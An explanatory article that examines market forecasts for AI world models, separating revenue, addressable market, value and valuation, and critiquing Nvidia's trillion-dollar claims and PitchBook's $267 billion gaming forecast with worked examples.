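# Market forecasts for world models: the trillion-dollar claims and how to test them

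## World models and what a market forecast measures

A world model is an AI system that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude learn mostly from text and predict the next word. World models learn mostly from video and other recordings of physical space, and they predict where things will be and how they will look a moment later. Since 2024 some of the best-known researchers in AI have founded companies to build such systems, and investors have put billions of dollars into them. Founders, chipmakers and analysts now estimate the technology's market at anywhere from hundreds of billions of dollars to $100 trillion. Readers need to know what the systems do and what the forecaster counted to judge any of these figures.

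*Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'* (Goldman, 2026) describes, among other uses, a self-driving car that must predict what happens if a child runs into the street. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and the child steps out 25 metres ahead. The world model takes the current scene from the cameras and one possible action at a time, and computes what will probably follow. If the car holds its speed, it reaches the child's path in 1.8 seconds, while the child is in the middle of the lane. If it brakes hard at once, it stops after about 12 metres. If it swerves, it meets an oncoming cyclist. Separate software ranks the three predictions and applies the brakes.

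The difficult part comes a second earlier, while a parked van still hides the child. A useful model has to keep the child in its record of the scene, moving at the same pace, even though no camera can see the child. Much current video generation fails at this. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a video in which a dog runs behind a love seat, its collar disappears, and the love seat has become a sofa by the time the camera pans back. The generator predicted what would look plausible next but kept no stable record of what was in the room.

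Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write the idea as a probability:

p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

The inputs, written after the bar, are the current state of the world (s) and the action (a). The predictions, written before it, are the next state, the next observation (o), which is what the sensors will pick up, and a reward (r), which is a score for how well things are going. The state covers the whole situation, including the child behind the van. Sensors catch only part of it, so the system has to infer the state from its history of observations and actions. The formula does not require the system to produce a picture. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached superhuman play while predicting only the quantities that its planning needed.

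The idea is much older than the industry. In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who co-founded the start-up World Labs, traces the phrase to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that people think by trying out events on a miniature copy of the world in their heads. A 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber revived the idea in modern AI. It showed that an AI agent could learn a compressed model of its surroundings and then train entirely inside that model, in what Ha described to Goldman as "hallucinated dreams".

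### What goes by the name

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, told a podcast that "world model" is turning into a buzzword, according to the Associated Press' *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). He reserves the term for something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Others use it far more loosely. Li points out that the term covers both a video model that draws beautiful but impossible flames and a physics engine that computes real combustion. She proposes sorting the systems by what they output.

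Renderers produce images for people to look at, so visual quality matters most. They include text-to-video tools and interactive systems such as Google's Genie 3, which generates each frame as the user moves. Li writes that the buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but would fall apart if a viewer tried to drive through the city below. The customers are in games, film and advertising, and Li considers renderers by far the most commercially mature kind of world model.

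Simulators output the state itself, as shapes, positions and physical behaviour that a computer program can calculate with. An architect can use one to check a building, and a robotics company can use one to train its control software in situations that would be dangerous or expensive to stage. Simulators are harder to build, partly because three-dimensional data with material and physical properties is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video. Reality also often behaves differently from the simulation a robot learned in, a problem engineers call the sim-to-real gap. A generated scene can look right but contain surfaces that pass through each other, which makes the physics computed from it invalid.

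A planner takes in what a robot or car perceives, along with a goal, and returns the next action. LeCun's kind of world model is the part of such a system that predicts what each candidate action would lead to. The commercial aim is a machine that does physical work. According to Li, as of June 2026, almost all the impressive robot demonstrations of the previous two years came from tightly constrained laboratory setups, with few objects and short tasks.

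Li's ranking deserves some caution, because World Labs makes simulators and her essay argues that simulation is the most consequential of the three. Her admission about planners is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on an industry in which her company hopes to sell. It also matters a great deal for forecasts, because the trillion-dollar sums rest mostly on machines that act in the physical world, while the product with paying customers today makes images. The categories do overlap, however. World Labs' Marble uses the same model to generate a scene for viewing and collision meshes, the invisible surfaces that a physics engine needs to make objects bump into each other.

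### The builders and what they sell

*From Words to Worlds* (Shimel, 2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Meta, Runway, Odyssey, Decart, Waymo, Waabi and Wayve as builders of world models, along with the two start-ups with the most famous founders, World Labs and LeCun's AMI Labs. The list includes large companies that can fund the work from other income, self-driving companies that need the models for their own cars, and young firms that must eventually support themselves by selling the models.

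World Labs raised $230 million at a $1 billion valuation when it launched in August 2024, according to Futurum's *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*. In early 2026 it raised another $1 billion from investors including the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia and the design-software company Autodesk, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD on the round. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* that AMD then agreed to buy the company for $8.2 billion in AMD stock. The two companies signed the deal in September and expect to close it by the end of 2026 if regulators approve.

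AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) had about a dozen employees when it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. The trade site VKTR reported that the company had no product or revenue and, by its own admission, no near-term prospect of either. Odyssey, a smaller Palo Alto firm whose founders come from the self-driving industry, is further along. Odyssey (2026) announced a $310 million round in June at a $1.45 billion valuation.

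Some of these investors are also suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Odyssey took Nvidia's money* (2026), Amazon, one of Odyssey's backers, became its preferred cloud provider in the same deal and supplies it with Amazon's own chips. AMD had worked with World Labs on running World Labs' models on AMD hardware before making its offer. A chip or cloud company can profit from a stake in a world-model start-up through sales of computing, even if the start-up never earns much. Its investment is therefore weaker evidence about the start-up's market than the same sum from a backer that doesn't sell to the start-up.

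The firms have said much less about products and customers than about money. World Labs has the widest range of products. According to the dates in its *Research & Insights*, the company opened Marble to everyone in November 2025, added a public API for the model in January 2026, and introduced a newer model, Atlas, in September. When World Labs (2026) announced the sale to AMD, it gave no revenue figure or customer count. Odyssey offers its Odyssey 2 model through a similar API. Decart, in Tel Aviv, has tools that let people try on clothes virtually and video streamers change their surroundings while on air. Google has shown Project Genie as a research preview.

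Fortune (2025) reported that Nabla, a health-technology company, will get first access to AMI Labs' models to build medical AI that could win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, ran Nabla before taking the job and stays on as Nabla's chairman, so the arrangement is little evidence of what an unconnected hospital supplier would pay.

Oliver Cameron, Odyssey's co-founder, gave Goldman a much wider list of applications: "robotics, gaming, education, health care, defense". He was asking what prediction might make possible, and the list is reasonable as a statement of ambition. But adding up the sizes of those five industries doesn't show how much world models could earn, because nobody yet knows what share of any of them a world model could capture. The Associated Press noted in June that world models' near-term applications were less apparent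 than those of AI coding tools, even as venture capitalists kept investing.

### Six different dollar figures

Headline writers report at least six different dollar quantities and call most of them "the market". A hypothetical company illustrates the differences. It sells a simulator in which warehouse operators rehearse their robots' movements, for $100,000 a year per warehouse. About 50,000 warehouses could use it, and 1,000 have bought it. Each buyer saves $300,000 a year in labour, before paying the subscription. The company spends $40 million a year on cloud computing from outside providers to run the service. Investors put in $50 million in earlier years and $200 million this year, the latter for one fifth of the shares.

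| Quantity | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor revenue | What customers pay the sellers in a year | 1,000 × $100,000 = $100 million |
| Total addressable market (TAM) | Yearly revenue if every possible customer bought | 50,000 × $100,000 = $5 billion |
| Economic value | The whole yearly benefit, whoever receives it | 1,000 × $300,000 = $300 million |
| Contribution to GDP | The company's value added: sales minus bought inputs | $100 million − $40 million = $60 million |
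| Capital invested | Money that investors have put in so far | $50 million + $200 million = $250 million |
| Company valuation | The price of all the shares at the latest sale | $200 million × 5 = $1 billion |

All six amounts are correct, though the largest is more than eighty times the smallest. On the same day, one article could call the company's product "a $5 billion opportunity" and another could call it "a $100 million business."

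The TAM is the easiest of the six to inflate because it assumes that every possible customer pays the full price, which is rarely true. If 20,000 of the 50,000 warehouses are small sites where the simulator would save only $60,000 a year, none of them will pay $100,000 for it, and the figure drops from $5 billion to $3 billion even before accounting for competitors. Li's essay repeats Nvidia's claim that Omniverse, its platform for simulating factories and warehouses, has an addressable market of more than a trillion dollars. That is an estimate of what Nvidia could in principle sell, and readers cannot infer Omniverse's revenue from it.

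Economic value and vendor revenue can move in opposite directions. Of the $300 million in savings, the seller receives $100 million and the warehouses keep $200 million, so the seller's value capture, measured by revenue, is one third. If a rival offers an equally good simulator and the price falls to $50,000 while the number of customers stays the same, the savings are still $300 million a year, but the sellers together earn only $50 million. A forecaster can therefore be right that a technology will create enormous value while investors who bought shares because of that forecast lose money.

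The GDP row needs the most care. GDP is the sum of value added across all industries, and bought inputs are subtracted to prevent double counting. Adding the simulator company's $100 million in sales to its cloud supplier's $40 million gives $140 million, which counts the computing twice. Economists call that kind of total gross output, and it always exceeds value added. The $60 million is also only the company's own share. How much the whole economy grows depends on what happens to the workers the warehouses no longer need. If they find equally productive jobs, GDP could rise by as much as about $300 million. If they stay idle, the warehouses handle the same goods as before and GDP hardly changes.

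Unlike the other four, capital invested and valuation are not yearly amounts. The $250 million accumulated over the company's life and measures what investors spent in the hope of future profit. The valuation comes from a single transaction, in which someone paid $200 million for a fifth of the company, so the whole would cost $1 billion at that price. Reporters often leave out whether a valuation includes the new money. For AMI Labs, SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) gave $3.5 billion without qualification. VKTR specified that this was the value before the investment ("pre-money"), which makes it about $4.5 billion afterwards. The company had no vendor revenue when investors set this price.

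Most published numbers about world models are of these kinds. AMI's billion is capital invested, AMD's $8.2 billion is a valuation, and the Omniverse trillion is a TAM. Readers need to know which row each figure belongs in before comparing Nvidia's $100 trillion for all physical work with PitchBook's forecast of hundreds of billions for world models in video games.

### Top-down, bottom-up and the growth rate

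Forecasters estimate the size of a future market in one of two ways. A top-down forecast starts from the size of an existing industry and assumes a share of it. If operators spend $500 billion a year running warehouses and 1 percent of that will go to simulation, the market is $5 billion. A bottom-up forecast multiplies expected customers by price. If 10,000 warehouses subscribe by 2031 at $100,000 each, the market is $1 billion.

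Both estimates contain a guess, but the bottom-up guess is easier to check. No observation supports the 1 percent, and half a percent would be just as defensible and would halve the result. A sceptic can check the 10,000 warehouses by counting the sites that run enough robots to need a simulator, surveying a sample of them, and tracking how many of the first 1,000 customers renew. Top-down figures are most useful as ceilings. Warehouse operators will not spend more on simulation than it saves them, so their total costs limit the market, but that limit is so high that almost any forecast falls below it.

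A bottom-up estimate also shows the costs. Cameron has said that each user of Odyssey 2 takes up one Nvidia H200 chip, which Goldman says can cost up to $40,000. A million simultaneous users would therefore need a million chips, or up to $40 billion of hardware. At that price, a chip used around the clock for four years costs about $1.14 an hour. If it is used only eight hours a day, it costs about $3.40 an hour. Neither figure includes electricity, staff or profit. Better software and cheaper chips will reduce these costs, perhaps quickly. But a forecaster who multiplies the number of the world's gamers by a monthly fee is assuming that costs will fall far enough for the fee to cover them, and should state by when.

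Forecasters usually compress the path from today's figure to the future one into a compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly growth that leads from the first number to the last:

(last / first)^(1/years) − 1

The invented simulator's revenue goes from $100 million in 2026 to $1 billion in 2031. That is a tenfold increase over five yearly steps, and 10^(1/5) is about 1.585, so the growth rate is 58.5 percent a year. Mistakenly counting the six calendar years from 2026 to 2031 instead of the five steps between them would give 47 percent.

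A high rate often reflects a small starting point. If revenue in 2026 had been $50 million, reaching the same $1 billion in 2031 would have required growth of 82 percent a year, which sounds like a bolder forecast even though the final market is the same size. The rate is also not evidence that growth will be steady or happen at all, because the forecaster chose the final figure first and computed the percentage from it. Extending the rate beyond the forecast is even riskier. At 58.5 percent a year, the company would reach its entire $5 billion TAM about eight and a half years after 2026, and no customers would be left to support further growth.

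The growth-rate formula works on any pair of amounts, including amounts unrelated to sales. World Labs' valuation rose from $1 billion in August 2024 to AMD's figure of $8.2 billion 25 months later, or about 175 percent a year.

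## Nvidia's $50 trillion and $100 trillion claims

The largest figures for world models come from Nvidia. In September 2025 Rev Lebaredian, its vice president of simulation technology, told the Financial Times that the opportunity is "essentially" $100 trillion if machines can understand the physical world and operate in it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has used the same figure, and has also put physical AI, the industry's name for AI that senses and acts in the physical world, at $50 trillion. Huang was chief executive when he made these remarks. *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO* (Revell, 2026) reports that he left the post in November 2026.

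### Where the two numbers appear

NVIDIA's *GTC 2025* (2025), a summary of the company's annual conference, put physical AI "for industrial and robotics" at $50 trillion and named manufacturing, logistics and health care among the industries it would change. Huang repeated the figure in his May 2025 shareholder letter, printed in the company's annual review (NVIDIA, 2025), for work "from assembly lines to city streets". At a conference in Paris, he applied it to factories, transportation and humanoid robots, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia believes physical AI systems are a $50 trillion market opportunity*. A year after the letter, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang on why ‘agentic’ will rewire a $50 trillion economy*, reported a list of manufacturing plants, warehouses, logistics networks, roads and cities.

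Nvidia kept the $50 trillion total each time it changed the list of industries. If it had added up statistics for each industry, dropping health care or adding roads would have changed the sum. Neither the letter nor the conference summary contains a calculation, so the $50 trillion is probably a round number for the physical part of the economy.

Huang uses the $100 trillion figure even more loosely. A heading in the annual review refers to "$100 Trillion of Industry" that Omniverse will help to transform, and a few pages later Huang writes of "the $100 trillion global economy". The same document calls robotics a "multitrillion-dollar opportunity" and physical AI a $50 trillion one, although Nvidia sells largely the same products for both. In the keynote transcript from NVIDIA (2026), Huang thanks the 450 companies sponsoring that year's conference and guesses that "100% of the $100 trillion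 of industry" is in attendance. There he is plainly describing the size of his customers' industries, not forecasting Nvidia's sales.

The clearest explanation comes from Huang's talk with Cisco's chief executive in February 2026. Fintool's *Jensen Huang at Cisco AI Summit* (2026), an article written by the firm's AI agent, quotes him as putting the IT industry at about $1 trillion and the world economy at about $100 trillion. He added that for the first time "we're gonna be exposed to all of that". The article's opening paragraph turns this into "a $100 trillion total addressable market". Being exposed to an economy is a much weaker claim than being able to sell to all of it, but the stronger claim is the one that gets repeated.

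Huang has been vaguer about particular kinds of machines. At the CES trade show in January 2025, he predicted that self-driving would be the first "multi-trillion-dollar robotics industry" (Fortune, 2025). He later told Bloomberg that humanoid robots were likely to be the next one, according to Benzinga's *Tesla's Optimus May Be The First Humanoid Robot To Achieve High Volume*. Banks' forecasts for humanoids are far more detailed, and they vary widely.

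### GDP, value added and gross output

World GDP passed $100 trillion a few years ago, so Huang's figure for the world economy is a fair approximation. But GDP includes rents, bank fees, teaching and legal advice as well as manual work. For sellers of physical AI to take in $100 trillion a year, their customers would have to spend the world's entire income on it.

If physical AI raised world output by a tenth, its economic value would be about $10 trillion a year, and the sellers would keep part of that. Huang's comparisons are also hard to reconcile with each other. In May 2026 he told CNBC that the service industry is 100 times larger than the software industry, as Lichtenberg reported. If software takes in close to the $1 trillion that Huang gave for all of IT three months earlier, services alone would roughly equal the whole world economy, which also includes factories.

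The $50 trillion would be half of world GDP. Manufacturing, the largest industry Huang names, contributes only about a sixth of GDP, and adding transport, warehousing and all of health care would still leave the total well short of half. So the figure can't be the value added of these industries, and looks much more like their gross output, meaning their total sales.

An invented supply chain shows how much the two can differ. A mine sells iron ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a washing-machine factory, which sells the machines to households. For simplicity, the mine buys nothing from other companies.

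| Stage | Sales | Bought inputs | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron mine | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Steelworks | $60 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Washing-machine factory | $150 million | $60 million | $90 million |
| Total | $230 million | $80 million | $150 million |

Households bought $150 million worth of washing machines, and that amount enters GDP. Gross output is $230 million because it includes the ore three times (on its own, in the price of the steel, and in the price of the machines) and the steel twice.

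Gross output also depends on how production is divided among companies. Suppose the factory turns its motor and drum workshop into a separate company, which buys the $60 million of steel and sells parts to the old factory for $100 million. The same people make the same machines in the same buildings, so value added is still $150 million, but total sales rise to $330 million.

Most of the value of what manufacturers sell comes from inputs they buy, often through long chains of suppliers. If their sales are roughly three times their value added, then value added of about $17 trillion, a sixth of world GDP, corresponds to about $50 trillion in sales. Nvidia's $50 trillion figure may come from this calculation.

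A robot maker can't capture all of those sales. The washing-machine factory spends $60 million of its $150 million on steel, which it needs whoever does the assembling. The remaining $90 million covers wages, profit, taxes and wear on equipment. If $50 million of that is wages, free robots that replaced every worker would save the factory $50 million a year, a third of its sales. Robots might also waste less steel or run through the night, so wages are not a strict limit on the market, but they are a far better starting point than sales for estimating it.

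### The case for counting wages

Huang's best argument is about wages. At the Cisco event he said that the IT industry had always made "screwdrivers and hammers", tools that other people use, and that it would now create "augmented labor". The shareholder letter similarly describes software that "does the work itself". If Huang is right, wages are a better starting point for a forecast than what companies spend on software today.

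A warehouse might employ 40 pickers at $45,000 a year each and spend $60,000 a year on software. A software company that persuades it to double its software budget earns another $60,000 a year. A robotics company that rents out machines to do the work of 30 pickers at half the wage earns 30 × $22,500 = $675,000 a year. That is more than eleven times the software budget, and the warehouse saves $675,000 as well. A forecast based on the existing market for warehouse software would miss this revenue.

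Nvidia's own sales are a reason to take its claims seriously. The company took in $130.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and it reported $115.8 billion for the single quarter that ended in October 2026. An analyst who had applied a normal growth rate to the earlier market for data-centre chips would have greatly underestimated this growth.

Even so, the wage argument supports a smaller number than Huang takes from it, because it applies only to work that somebody is already paid to do. According to Fintool, Huang's favourite example is the self-driving car as a "digital chauffeur", a service worth far more than the car itself over its lifetime. That is right for a taxi firm or a haulage company, because the machine could remove the large cost of a driver. But most private motorists drive themselves for nothing, and what they would pay to stop depends on how much they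 value the time, not on a chauffeur's wages. That could add up to a great deal of money, and GDP leaves out unpaid driving, so on this point Huang's base may even be too small.

Huang also overstates how new the territory is. Lichtenberg paraphrases him as saying that factories, warehouses, logistics networks, roads and cities had been essentially untouched by IT and software. The same article describes FedEx, which began building a digital twin (a running computer model) of its supply chain in 2020 and now runs five million workflows a month on one supplier's software. A logistics company like that already uses software and has taken some of the easier savings. The remaining work is mainly the lifting, driving and sorting that software alone could not do. That work is harder to automate, but it is also where a world model might matter most.

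### What happens to the price

The robotics company in the warehouse example could charge half the wage because nobody else sold such a robot. Suppose a robot that does one picker's work costs $10,000 a year to build, power and repair, spread over its life. A second company could then charge $18,000 a year and make a good profit, and a third could charge $14,000. The warehouse would never pay more than the wage, but with several sellers, the price depends more on their costs. If the price settles at $12,000, the sellers share $360,000 a year instead of $675,000, and the warehouse keeps the difference, as it would if the price of the warehouse simulator fell.

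Lower prices also bring in new customers. To earn as much at $12,000 as at $22,500, the industry has to rent out 1.875 times as many robots. The first warehouse can't supply that growth, because it would need 56 robots and had only 40 pickers. The extra demand has to come from smaller sites, countries with lower wages, or tasks that nobody performs today because labour is too expensive. This may well happen, and the market could then grow while prices fall, but multiplying today's jobs by today's wages doesn't estimate any of that demand. Wages won't stay fixed either. If many warehouses replace pickers at once, the remaining pickers may accept less, which lowers the most that a company can charge for a robot.

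Competition may be even harsher for world models than for robots, partly because of Nvidia. In June 2026 it introduced Cosmos 3, a world model for robots and self-driving cars. Nvidia trained it on nearly a billion images, 400 million real and synthetic videos, and recordings of human and robot actions, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026). Nvidia releases the model openly, and in its August results NVIDIA (2026) called it the first "fully open" frontier model of its kind. A robot maker that can start from Cosmos for free will pay World Labs or AMI Labs only for what their models do better. Sellers can still charge for better accuracy, support, or accepting liability when something goes wrong, but they would find it hard to charge a share of a worker's wage.

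The world model also has a limited role in Nvidia's own account of robotics. The annual review describes three computers that a robot maker needs. The first trains the AI, the second runs Omniverse and Cosmos to simulate the robot's surroundings, and the third is inside the robot. The robot maker must also pay for motors, hands, batteries, installation and repairs. The suppliers of all these things will share the wage budget, whatever its size, with the company that made the world model.

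### The "if" and the missing date

Most of the uncertainty is in Lebaredian's condition that machines can understand the physical world and operate in it. Huang acknowledged part of the difficulty at CES in January 2026, when he called the physical world "diverse and unpredictable" (Fortune, 2026). Li's point that the best robot demonstrations come from tightly controlled laboratories suggests that much work remains.

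The condition is also incomplete because it covers only ability. A robot that made hotel beds as well as an experienced cleaner would understand the physical world and operate in it, but hardly any hotel would buy one at a cost of $80 an hour. Reliability matters too. If a robot makes 99 beds out of 100 correctly, the hotel may still need somebody to find the one it got wrong. Insurers and safety regulators will have their own requirements.

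Machines will probably manage some jobs long before others, so it is also misleading to treat the "if" as coming true for the whole economy at once. Driving a forklift around a mapped warehouse is a much narrower problem than repairing the pipes in an old house, where the plumber doesn't know what is behind the wall. Lebaredian's sentence is compatible with machines doing a tenth of physical work in 2040 or nearly all of it. A useful forecast would name the jobs and say when machines will do them at a lower cost than people.

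Neither Lebaredian nor Huang gave a year for these totals, and their value to an investor depends heavily on the year. To someone who could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, $1 trillion of revenue arriving in ten years is worth about $390 billion today ($1 trillion / 1.1¹⁰), ignoring the costs of earning it. The same revenue arriving in forty years is worth about $22 billion. A claim without a date also can't be proved wrong, because if physical AI is still a small business in 2040, a defender could say the opportunity is still ahead.

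Nvidia can make forecasts that people can check. In the shareholder letter, Huang expected up to half a trillion dollars of AI infrastructure to be built in the United States within four years, which gives an amount, a place and a deadline. Nvidia also forecasts its revenue one quarter ahead. In August 2026 it predicted $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2 percent, for the quarter to October, and the result was $115.8 billion, 7 percent above the forecast. Readers can tell that this careful short-term forecast was too low only because Nvidia gave a number and a date, and the error is a reason not to dismiss everything its executives predict.

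### What Nvidia earns from physical AI

Nvidia no longer reports a separate figure for cars and robots. It divides its revenue into Data Center and Edge Computing. In the quarter to October 2026, Data Center brought in $107.6 billion and Edge Computing brought in $8.2 billion, up 42 percent on a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). In the previous quarter's results, Nvidia listed a chip for Windows PCs and a desk-side AI computer under Edge Computing, alongside its robotaxi and humanoid platforms, so much of the $8.2 billion has nothing to do with physical AI. Even if all of it came from physical AI, four such quarters would total $32.8 billion, less than a tenth of one percent of $50 trillion.

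A year earlier, Nvidia still published an automotive figure. It reported automotive revenue of $592 million for the same quarter of 2025, up 32 percent on the year, out of total revenue of $57.0 billion. Four quarters at that level come to about $2.4 billion, or one dollar for every $21,000 of Huang's $50 trillion. The comparison shows how much of the claim depends on future growth, but it sets one supplier's sales against what Huang presents as an opportunity for a whole industry, and a small start does not rule out a large market later.

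These figures also leave out some physical AI sales. When a carmaker buys Nvidia's chips to train its driving software, Nvidia counts the sale under Data Center. This may explain why GamesBeat reported an expected $5 billion for Nvidia's automotive business in 2025, about twice what the published automotive line was bringing in. Outsiders can't tell from Nvidia's results how much of the $107.6 billion belongs to robots and cars. Nvidia's physical AI business is certainly larger than its automotive line, and could be much larger.

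Edge Computing, the segment that includes cars and robots, is nevertheless growing more slowly than the rest of the business. Data Center revenue rose by 110 percent over the year, while Edge Computing's share of total revenue fell from about 10 percent to 7 percent, even though its sales grew quickly by the standards of most companies. Nvidia's growth is good evidence that AI laboratories and cloud companies want its chips, but it provides little evidence about whether warehouses and hospitals will pay for robots.

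Nvidia has a reason to favour large forecasts because it sells chips to the companies pursuing these markets. It doesn't build its own robots or cars, and Lebaredian told Fortune that the strategy is to supply the picks and shovels. As with its stakes in start-ups, Nvidia can profit from chip sales even if the buyers never earn much. At the Cisco event where he compared IT with the whole world economy, Huang also addressed companies wondering about the return on their AI spending. "I wouldn't go there," he said, because the return on a new technology is hard to put into a spreadsheet at the beginning.

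## PitchBook's $267 billion for world models in video games

Nvidia's totals have no date and no published calculation. PitchBook, which sells data on private companies and their investors, has published a dated forecast. Its *2026 Artificial Intelligence Outlook* (Wright, Javaheri and colleagues, 2025) puts the total addressable market for world models in gaming at $190 billion in 2025 and $267 billion in 2030, or growth of 7 percent a year. This is the largest of the 14 AI markets the report sizes for 2030, and nearly twice its figure for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

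### Where the $190 billion comes from

The 2025 figure, $190 billion, is the stranger of the two. Hardly anyone was selling world models that year, and the figure is more than Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Eric Bellomo, the PitchBook analyst who covers gaming, picked world models as the industry's most promising AI investment, but he calls them "still experimental" in the same report.

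The number makes sense as the size of the whole games industry. Newzoo's *Global Games Market Report* (2025), which came out two months before PitchBook's, put worldwide spending on games at $188.8 billion for 2025. PitchBook lists Newzoo among its sources and probably rounded this figure up. It also labels the table "Geography: US", which can't be right for this row, because Newzoo's 2025 total for the United States is only $50.8 billion, according to the trade site App2Top. Wright and colleagues partly explain the problem when they note that many of their totals are large because the broader sectors, such as gaming, "already existed in a big way".

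Buying a Mario game adds to PitchBook's total even if Nintendo has never used a world model. For $267 billion to be the addressable market for world models, every game sold in 2030 would have to be a world-model product, and the company selling the model would have to collect the full price.

The growth between the two dates doesn't isolate world models either. In October 2025 Newzoo expected the industry to reach $206.5 billion in 2028, growing about 3 percent a year, which would bring it to about $219 billion in 2030. The $48 billion gap between that and PitchBook's total could generously have been credited to world models, but most of it disappeared when Newzoo raised its 2028 forecast to $234.4 billion, as App2Top reports. Extending the new forecast at its own rate of about 5 percent a year gives $259 billion in 2030. The remaining $8 billion gap is well within the error of any such projection.

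Wright and colleagues also report that investors put $1.2 billion into world models from 2022 to 2025. Because this is investment, comparing it with the $267 billion doesn't show how much sales will grow. The figure is also out of date, since World Labs and AMI Labs together raised about $2 billion in the first months of 2026.

### How large the games industry is

A top-down forecast can be no better than its base, and estimates of the base here, the size of the games market, differ by more than $150 billion. Newzoo counts what players spend on games, in-game items and subscriptions. It leaves out consoles and other hardware, advertising, taxes and second-hand sales. Bain's *Gamer Survey* (2025) also excludes hardware and advertising. PwC's *Global entertainment and media industry revenues to hit US$3.5 trillion by 2029* (2025) appears to include advertising in games. The consultancy BCG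 forecasts $350 billion for 2030, and its starting figure for 2025, reported by the newsletter gamedevreports in *BCG*, seems to include console sales. McKinsey's *Gaming’s next growth era* gives the broadest total, which includes hardware, in-game advertising and licensing as well as the games themselves.

| Source | Total | Year | Hardware | Advertising | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
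| Newzoo, October 2025 | $188.8 billion | 2025 | No | No | 3% a year to 2028 |
| Bain | $219 billion | 2024 | No | No | 4% a year to 2028 |
| PwC | $224 billion | 2024 | Unclear | Apparently | 5.7% a year to 2029 |
| BCG | $263 billion | 2025 | Apparently | Unclear | 6% a year, 2026 to 2030 |
| McKinsey | $360 billion | Not stated | Yes | Yes | 5% a year to 2030 |

Definitions explain much of the spread but not all of it. Bain and Newzoo leave out the same two large items, yet Bain's total for 2024 is $219 billion and Newzoo's is $182.5 billion. A single firm's figure can also change a lot. GamesBeat's *Global games revenue breached $200B in 2025* reports Newzoo's later total for 2025 as $201.6 billion, almost $13 billion more than Newzoo had estimated with less than three months of the year left. Exchange rates may explain some of the increase. The newsletter gamedevreports, in *Newzoo*,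 lists a favourable exchange rate among the reasons for Europe's growth, since the same purchases in euros convert to more dollars when the dollar is weak.

If PitchBook had applied its 7 percent to McKinsey's base, it would have forecast about $505 billion after five years, even though the prospects of world models would be no different.

### The case for a market in games

World models may still earn a good deal from games, partly because games are expensive to make. Bellomo puts the budgets of AAA titles, the industry's most expensive games, at $250 million to $700 million, and adds that *Grand Theft Auto VI* reportedly cost nearly $1 billion. Over the past decade, the number of people credited on open-world games, which let players roam a large map, has more than doubled. Much of their work goes into assets, meaning the buildings, objects and characters that fill the map. McKinsey reports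 that developers can expect generative AI to cut the cost of assets by 25 to 35 percent. A world model that turned a written description into a street, including the collision surfaces a game engine needs, would be well suited to making assets.

Studios have taken up AI quickly. BCG found that about a fifth of the games released on one online platform in the third quarter of 2025 disclosed AI use. But Bellomo finds that most developers rely on general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Runway, so this adoption isn't yet evidence of demand for world models.

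New kinds of play are a more ambitious prospect. A conventional game responds only to actions its programmers planned for. If a player dams a river in a game without rules for water, nothing happens. A world model that simulates rivers well could flood the valley, and the player could then row across it. Bellomo argues that such games could revive the industry's growth once developers have larger sets of three-dimensional data, cheaper computing and models with better memory. Memory may be the hardest of these, because players won't accept objects that change unexpectedly, such as a love seat that turns into a sofa. Bellomo's one example in the market table, *Whispers From the Star*, has the player talk to an AI-driven character. The game shows that AI can change how a game works, but it is weak evidence for generated worlds.

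World models could also let more people make games. BCG surveyed about 3,000 players and found that over 40 percent were consuming more content made by other players than a year earlier, but only 10 to 15 percent had ever made any. More players would probably do so if they could create a level by writing one sentence. Platforms such as Roblox already earn money from what their users create.

Finally, games are a low-risk place to start. A warehouse robot that misjudges the position of a shelf can injure someone, while the same mistake in a game is a visual glitch. Games also have customers who are used to paying for digital goods, 1.6 billion of them by Newzoo's count. Bellomo points out that gamers were early buyers of graphics chips and so helped turn Nvidia into a giant. The precedent is fair, but it fits a gaming forecast poorly because most of Nvidia's revenue now comes from data centres.

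### Savings on production are not new revenue

Bellomo's gaming chapter contains several reasons to expect much less than $267 billion. Players are "not yet willing to pay premiums for AI-generated content", large studios guard their own characters and stories, and Roblox is building its own generative tools. These points are about companies that sell AI for producing game content, a segment Bellomo considers overheated, but they also apply to companies that sell generated worlds. Bellomo also writes that gaming technology firms "face modest TAMs" and often use games to enter larger markets. There are few studios, and their tool budgets are a small fraction of what players spend.

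A hypothetical example shows why the two sums differ so much. A studio spends $300 million on a game, including $100 million on assets, and sells 6 million copies at $70, for $420 million. If a world model cuts the cost of the assets by 30 percent, the studio saves $30 million. Its profit rises, but players still pay $420 million, so the games industry's revenue doesn't change. The model's seller collects only part of the saving. If its share is one third, its revenue from this game is $10 million. With similar contracts for 100 equally expensive games a year, its annual revenue would be $1 billion, less than half a percent of PitchBook's total.

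Cheaper production could even shrink the industry's revenue. Suppose a rival studio uses the same tool and cuts its price, and the first studio has to follow by taking $5 off each copy. On 6 million copies, the whole $30 million saving goes to the players, and the industry's revenue from this game falls to $390 million.

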